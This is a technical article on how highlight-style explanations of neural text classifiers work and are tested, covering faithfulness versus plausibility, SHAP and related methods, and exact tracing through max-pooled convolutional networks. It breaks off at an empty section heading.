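# Text Classifiers That Highlight the Words Behind Their Predictions, and How the Highlights Are Tested

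## How a text classifier can show which words it used

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail services use them to separate spam from ordinary messages, companies use them to sort complaints by subject, and researchers have long tested new designs on sentiment classification, where the program labels a review as positive or negative. Many text classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples. People can learn almost nothing from those settings about why the network chose a class, so developers often add a display that highlights the words behind the prediction.

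Suppose a classifier labels an invented review, "An excellent cast and a moving story!", positive with a probability of 95 per cent, and the display highlights "excellent" and "moving". Most readers will take this to mean that the classifier called the review positive because of those two words, which could mean at least two things. The classifier might not have called the review positive without them, or they might have been enough for a positive label whatever else the review said. If "excellent" and "moving" are each enough on their own, the reviewer could have left out "excellent" without changing the label, even though that word is sufficient for it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a highlight alone does not determine which of these it means, and that only its purpose and use can.

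### From tokens to a probability

What it means for a word to count towards a prediction depends on how the classifier computes that prediction from the text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. Further layers then combine these vectors into representations of longer stretches of text. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that it is unclear how networks handle this composition, for instance what they do with a negation.

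From the last representation the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If the logit for "positive" is 2 and the logit for "negative" is −1, the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or about 0.95. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so many classifiers compute a single logit z and pass it through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In this example the difference is 3, and a single logit of 3 gives the same probability of 0.95.

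Because the curve from logit to probability is not a straight line, a word's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the review. Suppose the logit of 3 is a sum in which "excellent" contributes 2, "moving" contributes 1 and the other words contribute nothing. Removing "moving" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.88, a change of 7 percentage points. In a review with no other evidence, the same contribution of 1 from "moving" would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a change of 23 points.

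The numbers 2 and 1 in this example form an attribution, which gives each token a number for how much it counted towards the prediction. A rationale is cruder. It is a subset of the tokens, without numbers, offered as the reason for the prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), an early paper on models that select their own rationales, required the selected words to be few and to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) adds that the remaining words should not reveal the label, and that a rationale should consist of connected fragments rather than scattered single words. Researchers have turned both readings of "because" into scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when one deletes the rationale, and sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only the rationale.

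A display can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the few tokens with the highest numbers. "Excellent" and "moving" then receive the same colour, although one counted twice as much as the other. If the review had also contained "predictable", with a contribution of −1.5, that word would not be highlighted, even though it outweighed "moving".

### Faithful highlights and plausible ones

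Any highlight can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, and on its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

A classifier might learn to rely only on exclamation marks if they almost always came with praise in its training reviews. It would correctly label "An excellent cast and a moving story!" as positive. An accurate highlight would mark only the exclamation mark, which would look like a fault in the display. Nearly everyone would accept a highlight on "excellent" instead, although the classifier didn't use that word. Anyone with access to the classifier could check this by editing the review. Removing the exclamation mark would lower the probability of a positive label, while replacing "excellent" with "dreadful"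 wouldn't change it. Someone who saw only the highlight on "excellent" would expect the classifier to label "Dreadful, never again!" as negative, but the prediction would be positive.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of messages held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The highlight was valuable because it was implausible, and a method tuned to show sensible words would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant ones.

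Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging how faithful highlights are by how well people perform with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because a person who could tell by looking whether a highlight was faithful would already understand the model. They worry most about plausible but unfaithful explanations being shown to someone with power, such as a judge reading a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit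 of plausibility as an ethical issue, since persuasion serves whoever does the explaining.

The distinction still matters for newer models. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, find the tension between the two properties sharper in language models than in older classifiers. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls testing faithfulness an open validation problem.

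### Why lenders and hospitals want highlights

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that turns down an application to state the "principal reasons". The regulation's official interpretation requires that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues recount that the requirement was partly meant to discourage discrimination, which a lender could conceal if it were free to give any respectable-looking reason. The notice is also meant to let applicants see where they fell short or spot an error in their file. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but a final rule of 2026 left the regulation's notice requirements in place. They cover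 the factors in any credit model, whether or not it processes text.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu and a display that marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this evidence with what she knows about the patient and decide whether to accept the diagnosis. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the class the model had to predict. A model can score very well on such data by using the number. Its accuracy figures will not reveal this, but a highlight might if it is faithful.

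### Explaining afterwards or building it in

There are broadly two ways to get a highlight. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies after training, usually to a model that nobody designed with explanation in mind. Three such methods recur throughout the literature:

- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes words at random, records how the classifier scores each shortened copy, and fits a small linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original.
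- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each word with the average change it makes when it joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the words could join.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, embeddings of zeros) to the actual text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part on the way.

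A self-interpretable classifier needs no such addition, because its explanation comes straight from the computation that produced the prediction.

Post hoc methods can disagree even when each works as designed. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of 0 and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input with value 1 because it sets the minimum, while the Shapley rule behind SHAP splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a rule for the model's output when some features are missing,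 and the choice of rule changes the result.

Such choices can affect a loan applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using a Shapley rule to select the reasons given for refusing a loan, and Shanklin and colleagues examine the possible consequences. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the logit for default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The rule divides the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the entry for credit use was a mistake, correcting it would lower the logit by the full 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The rule calculates each factor's share of responsibility correctly, but the applicant needed to know what to fix.

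The two approaches are also less distinct than their names suggest. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) study networks in which each unit applies one of a few linear formulas, depending on its input. The most common such unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any one input, the formula each unit applies is fixed, so one can substitute each layer's formulas into the next until the whole network, up to the final softmax, reduces to a single linear formula, z = Ŵx + b̂.

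Suppose a small network computes the logit as 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂). At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the second unit receives −1 and outputs zero, so the logit is exactly 2x₁ + 2x₂. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, both units are active and the logit is exactly x₁ + 4x₂. For text, the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings, and adding up the terms that belong to one token gives a score for that token. Chu and colleagues apply this method to a network that has already been trained, so it is post hoc in the sense that it is applied after training, but it involves no approximation. Each formula holds only for inputs that put every ReLU in the same state as the original input did, and a network with a thousand ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states, so the method explains one prediction exactly without describing the whole model.

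The best-known argument for building interpretability in comes from Rudin (2018). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* holds that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model completely could simply replace it. Any other explanation will misdescribe the model somewhere, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves the user unsure about every case. Lundberg and Lee, who are on the other side of this dispute, say something similar when they define an explanation model as an interpretable approximation and grant that a simple model is its own best explanation. Rudin's argument seems sound against approximations such as LIME, but it does not apply to an exact read-out like the one above. The reason to distrust an explanation is therefore that it approximates the model, whether or not it is produced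 after the prediction.

Rudin further argues that highlights show which parts of an input a model uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, an image classifier's highlighted regions look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Similarly, highlighting "excellent" in "hardly excellent" does not show whether "hardly" affected the prediction. A self-interpretable classifier has the same problem unless it also shows how it uses the highlighted words. She also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, but her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features such as age or number of past offences. Raw text does not come with such features, so each design's accuracy on text has to be tested separately.

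The main reply is that a readable part may depend on an unreadable one. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and want it to face the same tests as any post hoc method. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how the claim can fail for a design in which one network, the selector, picks out some words and a second network classifies from those words alone. An opaque classifier could first read the whole review and decide whether it is positive or negative. The selector would then pick the three most positive words if the decision was "positive" and the three most negative if it was "negative". Given three positive words, the second network would output "positive". The highlights would look sensible, and the second network would have used only those words, but the opaque classifier would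 already have made the decision. A single selector network could learn both to make the decision and to pick words that match it, and this would not be visible from outside.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two small models of this kind on sentences from film reviews, replacing one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". In a check of 100 replacements, human raters found the sentiment unchanged in 91. Among replacements that left the model's prediction the same, about a third changed the selected words in one model, and a little under a quarter did in the other. In the first model, which was also the more accurate, about 70 per cent of these changes were to words other than the one replaced. Graduate students with training in machine learning studied ten of the models' decisions and then tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about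 what guessing would give. The models are old and only modestly accurate (47 and 43 per cent on a five-grade scale), and an unstable selection can still be faithful, since the second network received only the selected words. The experiment does support the conclusion that people could not tell why the selector chose those words.

The objection is stronger for designs whose unreadable part processes more of the text before the highlight appears. A selector that processes the whole review can determine the class first and then choose words that fit it. A filter, which is a learned pattern that scores short runs of consecutive tokens, is much less able to do this. If it works directly on the embeddings of three tokens, its score for those three is the same whatever the rest of the review contains.

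## Tracing a decision back through max-pooling

A convolutional text classifier scores every short run of words in a text with a set of filters, keeps each filter's highest score, and combines those scores to choose a class. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the version that became standard, which has a single layer of filters. It improved on the best published results in four of seven tasks, including sentiment classification. Classifiers built on large pre-trained language models now outperform it, but developers still use it because it is small and needs little computing power. *Minerva* (2026), a paper on language models for cyber threat intelligence, describes a convolutional classifier that sorts a model's responses into two classes and gets 82.6 per cent of a balanced validation set right.

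The design lends itself to explanation because the network passes only the highest scores to the final formula, and each of those scores came from one identifiable run of words.

### From words to logits

The network first replaces each word with its embedding. For an n-gram, it joins the embeddings of the n words end to end into one long vector, u_i, where i is the position at which the n-gram starts. A filter f_j is a vector of the same length, whose numbers come from training. The network multiplies each number in u_i by the matching number in f_j and adds up the products:

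F_ij = u_i · f_j

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "superb" had the embedding (2, 0.5), and a filter for single words was (1, 2). The filter's score for "superb" would be 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0. If "wonderful" had the embedding (1.8, 0.5), it would score 2.8. Kim's embeddings have 300 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so a filter that scores one highly will usually do the same for the others. This can be a problem when classifying sentiment. In the pre-trained embeddings Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After further training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible".

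Max-pooling comes next. Each filter scores every n-gram of its length in the text, and the network keeps only the highest score. A ReLU turns that score into zero if it is negative:

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

A text of any length therefore yields the same number of values, one per filter. The last step multiplies these values by a table of weights W, which has a row for each class and a column for each filter, to give the logits:

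z = Wp, or for class k, z_k = W_k1 p_1 + … + W_km p_m

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Most versions also add constants, called biases, to the filter scores and the logits. A logit's bias is the same for every text, so one can list it as a separate term.

### An exact account of one prediction

For a given text, each pooled value is either zero or the score of one particular n-gram. Let i*(j) be the position of the n-gram that gave filter j its highest score. The logit for class k is then

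z_k = Σ_j W_kj · F_i*(j),j

where the sum runs over the filters whose highest score is positive. Each term leads back to one n-gram, and the terms add up to the logit with nothing left over. Following them back in this way is the trace. The method of Chu and colleagues rests on the same principle.

Suppose a network with two single-word filters classifies the review "a superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot". The praise filter scores "superb" 3.0 and "wonderful" 2.8, the complaint filter scores "dull" 2.0, and all other scores are 0. Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score, 3.0 and 2.0. To keep the weights simple, we use the first value as the logit for "positive" and the second as the logit for "negative". The margin between them is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.731 that the review is positive.

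The trace credits "superb" with 3.0 towards a positive label and "dull" with 2.0 against it. "Wonderful" gets no credit because leaving it out of this review would not change the probability. The network can still respond to "wonderful", which would have contributed 2.8 if "superb" had been missing. Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, interprets max-pooling as an existential quantifier ("there is" in logic). On this reading, a pooled value depends on whether a matching word occurs somewhere, and further matches add nothing.

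Other methods can also divide the same logit without a remainder. The Shapley rule behind SHAP averages each praise word's contribution over the two orders in which the words could be added to the review. "Superb" adds 3.0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 1.6, while "wonderful" gets the average of 2.8 and 0, which is 1.4. These credits also add up to 3.0, but they depend on versions of the review in which one or both words are missing. The trace uses only the scores that the network computed for the actual review, so it describes the prediction more literally but is a worse guide to what would happen if the review were different.

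*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), the paper from which Kim took max-pooling, contains an early form of the trace. It plots how many of a network's 300 pooled values came from each word position in a sentence. These counts leave out the weights, so a position could supply many values and still have little effect on the output.

The exact sum also requires the weights W to be the last step before softmax. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) notes that developers can insert more hidden layers after pooling, which makes the effect of each filter harder to separate.

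### N-grams that win by default

With a realistic number of filters, the trace gets long. Kim used 100 filters for each n-gram length of 3, 4 and 5 words. A 20-word sentence contains 51 n-grams of those lengths, and each of the 300 filters picks one of them. Highlighting every n-gram picked could easily colour the whole sentence.

Many of these n-grams scored low and were kept only because nothing else in the text scored higher. A filter that responds to complaints still has a highest-scoring n-gram in a review with no complaints, and the network adds that n-gram's score to the sum unless it is negative. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call such n-grams accidental, and use "deliberate" for n-grams that the filter kept because they scored high.

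They illustrate the problem with a network of ten filters trained on Amazon reviews of electronic products. One review praised an item that "fits perfectly", was "very well made" and "offers good protection". Six of the ten filters counted towards a negative label, and max-pooling still took the highest-scoring n-gram from each. For one of them, this was "good protection", with a score of 2.11. For another, it was "fits perfectly" (preceded by a word missing from the network's vocabulary), which scored 0.92 on that filter and 4.12 on a positive one. A full trace of this prediction would therefore list "good protection" as evidence that the review was negative, which would be arithmetically correct but hard for most readers to believe.

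To separate the two kinds, Jacovi and colleagues look for a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to the class for which it has the largest weight. They then run the network on many texts and record, for each text, the filter's pooled value and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold is the proportion of texts at or above it for which the network did predict that class:

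purity(t) = (texts with p_j ≥ t and the filter's class predicted) / (texts with p_j ≥ t)

Suppose a praise filter produces a value of 2 or more on 400 reviews, and the network labels 300 of them positive. The threshold of 2 then has a purity of 0.75. With two equally common classes, a filter whose values were unrelated to the prediction would have a purity of about 0.5 at any threshold. Jacovi and colleagues give each filter the lowest threshold that reaches a chosen purity.

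Jacovi and colleagues tested the thresholds by building them into the network, so that any pooled value below its filter's threshold became zero. On MR, a set of about 10,000 short extracts from film reviews, thresholds with a purity of 0.75 removed about 44 per cent of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99 per cent of its values, so it was unnecessary. They report similar results on the Amazon reviews.

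The experiment is good evidence that the network's overall accuracy does not depend on its low scores, but it is weaker evidence about any single prediction, because individual labels can change while accuracy stays the same. Purity also measures a filter's agreement with the final label rather than its effect on that label. In the original network, "good protection" did contribute 2.11, times a weight, toward a negative label, so a display that hides this n-gram while that network makes the predictions is tidier than the full trace but no longer exact. If the thresholds are kept in the network that makes the predictions, the trace is exact for that network and still omits the accidental n-grams, because they contribute nothing. On these data, keeping the thresholds would not reduce accuracy.

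The developer has to choose the purity value separately for each model and dataset. Jacovi and colleagues point out that in a network with more filters, each filter has less influence on the outcome and agrees with it less often. Requiring the same purity then discards more n-grams.

### What a filter responds to

A highlighted n-gram of three words raises the question of which of the three mattered. The score itself contains the answer. A three-word filter consists of three parts, or slots, one for each position, and the n-gram's score is the sum of three smaller dot products:

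F_ij = w_i · f_j(1) + w_(i+1) · f_j(2) + w_(i+2) · f_j(3)

Here w_i is the embedding of the word at position i and f_j(1) is the filter's first slot. In the network for electronics reviews, one filter's highest-scoring n-gram was "still working perfect". Its slot scores were 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, so "perfect" contributed most of the total of 6.42.

A filter can detect more than one kind of phrase, though people often describe it as a detector for just one. Jacovi and colleagues checked this by taking the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold and grouping them by their pattern of slot scores. One filter in a network trained on Yelp reviews had two groups. The larger one, with 83 per cent of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", whose scores typically rose from the first slot to the third. The other 17 per cent were phrases such as "go wrong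 when" and "go wrong pairing", with high scores in the first two slots and low scores in the third. "Go wrong" counts as praise in this network because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly write it after "can't" or "won't". A trace that highlighted "go wrong" in a positive review would therefore be accurate, even though it would look like an error. A developer could also learn from it that the network might score "things go wrong here" as praise.

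A slot can also lower a score. In one filter for electronics reviews, "is surprisingly good" scores 2.3 + 4.32 + 2.8 = 9.42. In the middle slot, "not" contributes −3.4, so "is not good" scores only 1.7. The filter has learned to suppress negated praise, which helps classification but makes highlighting harder. Another n-gram will probably outscore "is not good" in max-pooling, or the phrase will fall below the threshold, and in both cases the explanation omits it. Rudin's complaint that highlights do not show how a model uses a word applies especially here, because "not" changed the outcome and isn't even highlighted. Jacovi and colleagues propose marking such cases separately, by looking for n-grams that would pass the threshold without their negative slot scores but fail with them. The plain trace can't identify these cases because doing so requires scores that max-pooling discarded.

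Jacovi and colleagues used the same decomposition to calculate each filter's highest possible score, choosing the best word for each slot independently. For the filter that responds strongly to "still working perfect", the best combination is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0. Across that network's filters, the best n-grams found in real text scored on average 30 per cent less than the best possible ones. Some of the top words make no sense. For example, the second-best word for the first slot of the "still working perfect" filter is "crt", an old type of screen. Jacovi and colleagues explain that if "crt" seldom appears beside other high-scoring words, it seldom survives max-pooling, so training does little to correct its score.

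A list of a filter's highest-scoring words can therefore give a false picture of what it responds to in practice. The filters also pose a security problem, because someone could insert a few meaningless n-grams into a text and push the filters' scores far beyond their usual range, which might change the label. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. The trace would at least expose such an attack, because it would attribute the label to the inserted words.

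It is also unclear how much a highlighted phrase matters beyond its individual words. Libovický tried to replace a network's filters with plain rules about words. He trained networks on long film reviews, found the words that each slot in a filter scored highest, and labelled a review by whether more positive or more negative rules matched it. With single-word filters, the rules reached 83.0 per cent accuracy against the network's 83.4. When he added filters of up to five words, the network rose to 87.8 per cent but the rules stayed at about 82, whether a rule required all the words in an n-gram or any one of them. So the wider filters did something that his rules missed, though it may not have been much. A new linear classifier trained only on which of the extracted words and phrases were present reached about 86 per cent, and the larger networks also had more filters.

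Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, found that shuffling the words of film-review sentences reduced accuracy only slightly. Networks with seven-word filters on normal sentences did about as well as networks with single-word filters on shuffled ones. In sentiment classification, a highlight on "very well made" may therefore reflect the individual words more than their order, and the slot scores are worth showing alongside it.

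Madasu and Rao also question max-pooling itself. They kept each filter's second-highest score, or its third-highest and so on, instead of the highest. Accuracy went up and down without any pattern, and they conclude that a high score does not reliably mean an important feature. This is an argument about classifier design and doesn't undermine the trace, which would be just as exact if the network kept the second-highest score. But it is a reason to avoid calling the kept n-gram the most relevant one in the text, as papers on these networks often do, since the trace only identifies the n-gram that the network used.

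In a later study, *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) could compare the filters with the phrases that determined the labels. They ran 28,386 posts about Covid from the Chinese social network Weibo through a Baidu content-review service, which reports whether a post contains a blacklisted phrase and which one. They then trained a max-pooled network to predict which posts the service would flag, without telling it which phrases were blacklisted. The network was right on 87 per cent of new posts. By reading the filters' highest-scoring n-grams, they could identify at least five of the most common blacklisted phrases. For example, one filter's top n-gram was "Jiang Chaoliang is in Wuhan", and the name Jiang Chaoliang was on the blacklist. A logistic regression on n-grams recovered three of the five, and a topic model recovered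 none clearly.

This is encouraging, but it tests what the filters learned over thousands of posts, and a filter can be right in general while the explanation of a particular post is wrong. Ayers and colleagues also used a pre-trained language model whose embedding for each word depends on the rest of the post. They warn that an n-gram's score may therefore reflect context beyond its own words.

### Dividing the credit among the words

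Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, wanted to assign a number to every word. They claim that Jacovi and colleagues had not connected n-grams to the words in them, although slot scores do connect them. Cheng and colleagues add a rule for passing credit from the classes back to the words.

Their network differs from Kim's in that it takes each maximum over n-grams of every length from two to six words, whereas each of Kim's filters has a fixed length and its own maximum. Each of the newer network's 50 pooled values therefore leads back to a single n-gram, the highest-scoring one across those lengths.

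For an n-gram whose words have slot scores s_1 to s_n on one of these values, the share of word g is

share_g = s_g / (s_1 + … + s_n)

If the denominator is very close to zero, each word gets a share of 1/n instead. The method then multiplies each share by the pooled value and by that value's weight for a class, and adds up the results for each word over all the n-grams that contain it.

Suppose "not good" has slot scores of −1.5 for "not" and 2.5 for "good", with a total of 1.0. Dividing each score by the total gives shares of −1.5 and 2.5. These add up to 1 and correctly show that "good" raised the score to 2.5 and "not" lowered it to 1.0. But showing them as −150% and 250% would be misleading, and a display that marked only words with positive values would highlight "good" in "not good". Cheng and colleagues do something close to this in one of their displays, which replaces words that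 have negative values with asterisks.

When the filter has no bias, the division is unnecessary. The pooled value in the example is 1.0, and multiplying the shares by it gives back the slot scores of −1.5 and 2.5. With a bias, multiplying no longer undoes the division, because the rule also divides the bias among the words in proportion to their shares. Suppose the slot scores are −2.50 and 2.51 and the bias is 0.50. The slot scores sum to 0.01, so the shares are −250 and 251. The pooled value is 0.51, so the words receive −127.5 and 128.0. If the rule treated 0.01 as too close to zero, each word would receive 0.255, and their scores would no longer have opposite signs. Using the slot scores directly and listing the bias separately avoids both results.

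The rule also has trouble with repeated phrases, because it gives full credit to every n-gram whose score equals the maximum. If a review contains the same phrase twice, both copies get full credit even though the score counts only once toward the logit, so the credits add up to more than the logit. Crediting only one copy, or splitting the score between them, would restore the exact sum.

Cheng and colleagues compared their network with several others, including Kim's. R8 and R52 contain Reuters news stories sorted into 8 and 52 subjects, and TREC contains questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. Ohsumed contains medical abstracts, and 20NG contains messages from 20 newsgroups. The figures are percentages of texts labeled correctly.

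| Dataset | Kim's network | Cheng and colleagues | The same, with sentence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | 95.7 | 97.0 | – |
| R52 | 87.6 | 93.1 | – |
| TREC | 91.2 | 89.5 | – |
| Ohsumed | 58.4 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| 20NG | 82.1 | 83.4 | 85.6 |

They attribute the weaker result on TREC to the small dataset and to their randomly initialized embeddings. The second reason is weak, because Kim's network scored higher even with random embeddings. They describe Kim's network as using pre-trained embeddings, but 91.2 is the figure Kim reports for random ones, a lead of eight or nine of the 500 test questions. With pre-trained embeddings, Kim's versions scored between 92.2 and 93.6, so the gap to Kim's best version is about four points.

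The results on the news stories are closer to those of later models. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) lists only slightly higher accuracy for BERT, a pre-trained language model, at 97.49 per cent on R8 and 94.26 on R52. But in the same comparison, a version of fastText, which averages the embeddings of the words in a text, reaches 98.10 and 94.74. If averaging does this well, the subject of a news story must be fairly easy to tell from its vocabulary, so high accuracy on these two datasets is weak evidence that a design can handle harder texts.

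The last column of the table shows the effect of a method for long texts. Max-pooling keeps the same number of values for a page as for a sentence, so more and more of the text goes unused as it gets longer. Cheng and colleagues split the text into sentences, classify each one separately, and average the resulting probabilities. A sentence counts for more if its highest logit is larger:

α_i = exp(max z_i) / (exp(max z_1) + … + exp(max z_n))

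Suppose the reviewer in the superb film example had written "A superb film. A wonderful cast. A dull plot." The highest logits of the three sentences are 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0, which gives them weights of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. Their separate probabilities of being positive are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.12, and the weighted average is 0.81. Without the split, the review's probability of being positive would still be 0.731. "Wonderful" now counts because it is pooled separately from "superb".

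Cheng and colleagues say that the method keeps the network interpretable. That is true of each sentence, whose logits one can still trace exactly. The final probability cannot be traced in the same way, because it is a weighted average of the sentences' probabilities and no longer follows from a single sum of logits. A word can affect it by changing both the probability for its own sentence and the weight of that sentence. The word values cover only the logits, so an explanation of the whole text also needs to show the sentence weights.

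They also tried the network on 13,525 pieces of feedback from taxi users in China, sorted into seven categories. Using both the title and the body of each message, it classified 85.1 per cent correctly, against 84.5 for Kim's network, and sentence weighting raised this to 86.2. The test set had roughly 1,350 messages, so the 0.6-point lead over Kim's network amounts to about eight messages.

The paper offers only case studies to support the explanations themselves. In one, the network classified "how long would it take to get from earth to mars?" as a question about a number, with a probability above 0.99. Based on the word values, this came from "how long". A search of the training data for questions with the same pattern found "how long is the coney island boardwalk?", which also asks for a number. In another case, the network gave a small probability to the "number" class for a question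 about the difference between fatalism and determinism. Based on the word values, this came from "what is the", and the training data contained questions such as "what is the size of the largest akita?". This is a sensible way to look for the training examples behind a mistake, and a developer could respond by adding or correcting examples.

Cheng and colleagues also compared their word values with another network's attention weights on several TREC questions. They called the attention weights vague and said their own values located the right words accurately. But they judged the examples themselves, and did not delete words to see whether the prediction changed or ask anyone else which highlights were more useful.

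## A bank's convolutional classifier rewritten as linear formulas

Many developers put a hidden layer between max-pooling and the final sum so that the network can combine evidence in more complex ways, such as ignoring praise in a review full of complaints. With this layer, the trace alone no longer explains the logit exactly.

*Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to recover an exact sum. The five researchers worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo. A year earlier, four of them had tried another method in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020). It computed an approximate SHAP value for each pooled value and gave it to the n-gram that the filter had picked. The 2021 method replaces SHAP with the network's own arithmetic. Like the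 work of Chu and colleagues, it relies on the fact that a ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula for any one input.

### One formula for each region

Take the earlier review, "a superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot", in which the praise filter's pooled value p was 3.0 and the complaint filter's value c was 2.0. Suppose the network now has two hidden units between these values and the logit z:

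h₁ = ReLU(p − 0.5c)

h₂ = ReLU(c − 1)

z = h₁ − h₂

The two units receive 2.0 and 1.0. Both numbers are positive, so one can leave the ReLUs out:

z = (p − 0.5c) − (c − 1) = p − 1.5c + 1

For this review the logit is 3.0 − 3.0 + 1 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.731, as before. "Superb" contributes 3.0 and "dull" contributes −3.0. The remaining 1 is a constant that does not depend on any word.

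Other reviews can switch one or both units off, and each combination has its own formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | p − 1.5c + 1 |
| on | off | p − 0.5c |
| off | on | 1 − c |
| off | off | 0 |

The lines p = 0.5c and c = 1 divide the possible pairs of values into four regions, one for each row. In the third row, where the complaint score is more than 1 and at least twice the praise score, praise has no effect.

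A formula that is exact for a review can still give the wrong logit after an edit. If the reviewer deleted "dull", c would fall to 0, and the formula for the original review would give a logit of 4.0. But the deletion would also switch off h₂, so the second row's formula would apply and the network's logit would be 3.0.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for networks of any depth. With one hidden layer it is

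z = W₂DW₁θ + W₂Db₁ + b₂

Here θ is the list of pooled values, W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and W₂ and b₂ are those of the output layer. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The papers call each such formula a local linear model (LLM), not to be confused with a large language model.

Aletheia, the software that Sudjianto and colleagues wrote to extract the formulas, lists only the regions that contain training examples, but there can still be far too many to read. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units each on about 7,900 credit records from the scoring company FICO and got 7,423 formulas, almost one per record. About 98 per cent of the regions contained a single record or only records with the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues question the reliability of the formulas in such small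 regions. Each formula reproduces the network's output exactly, but there are no other records to check whether its coefficients reflect anything general about borrowers.

### Fewer regions, and what they cost

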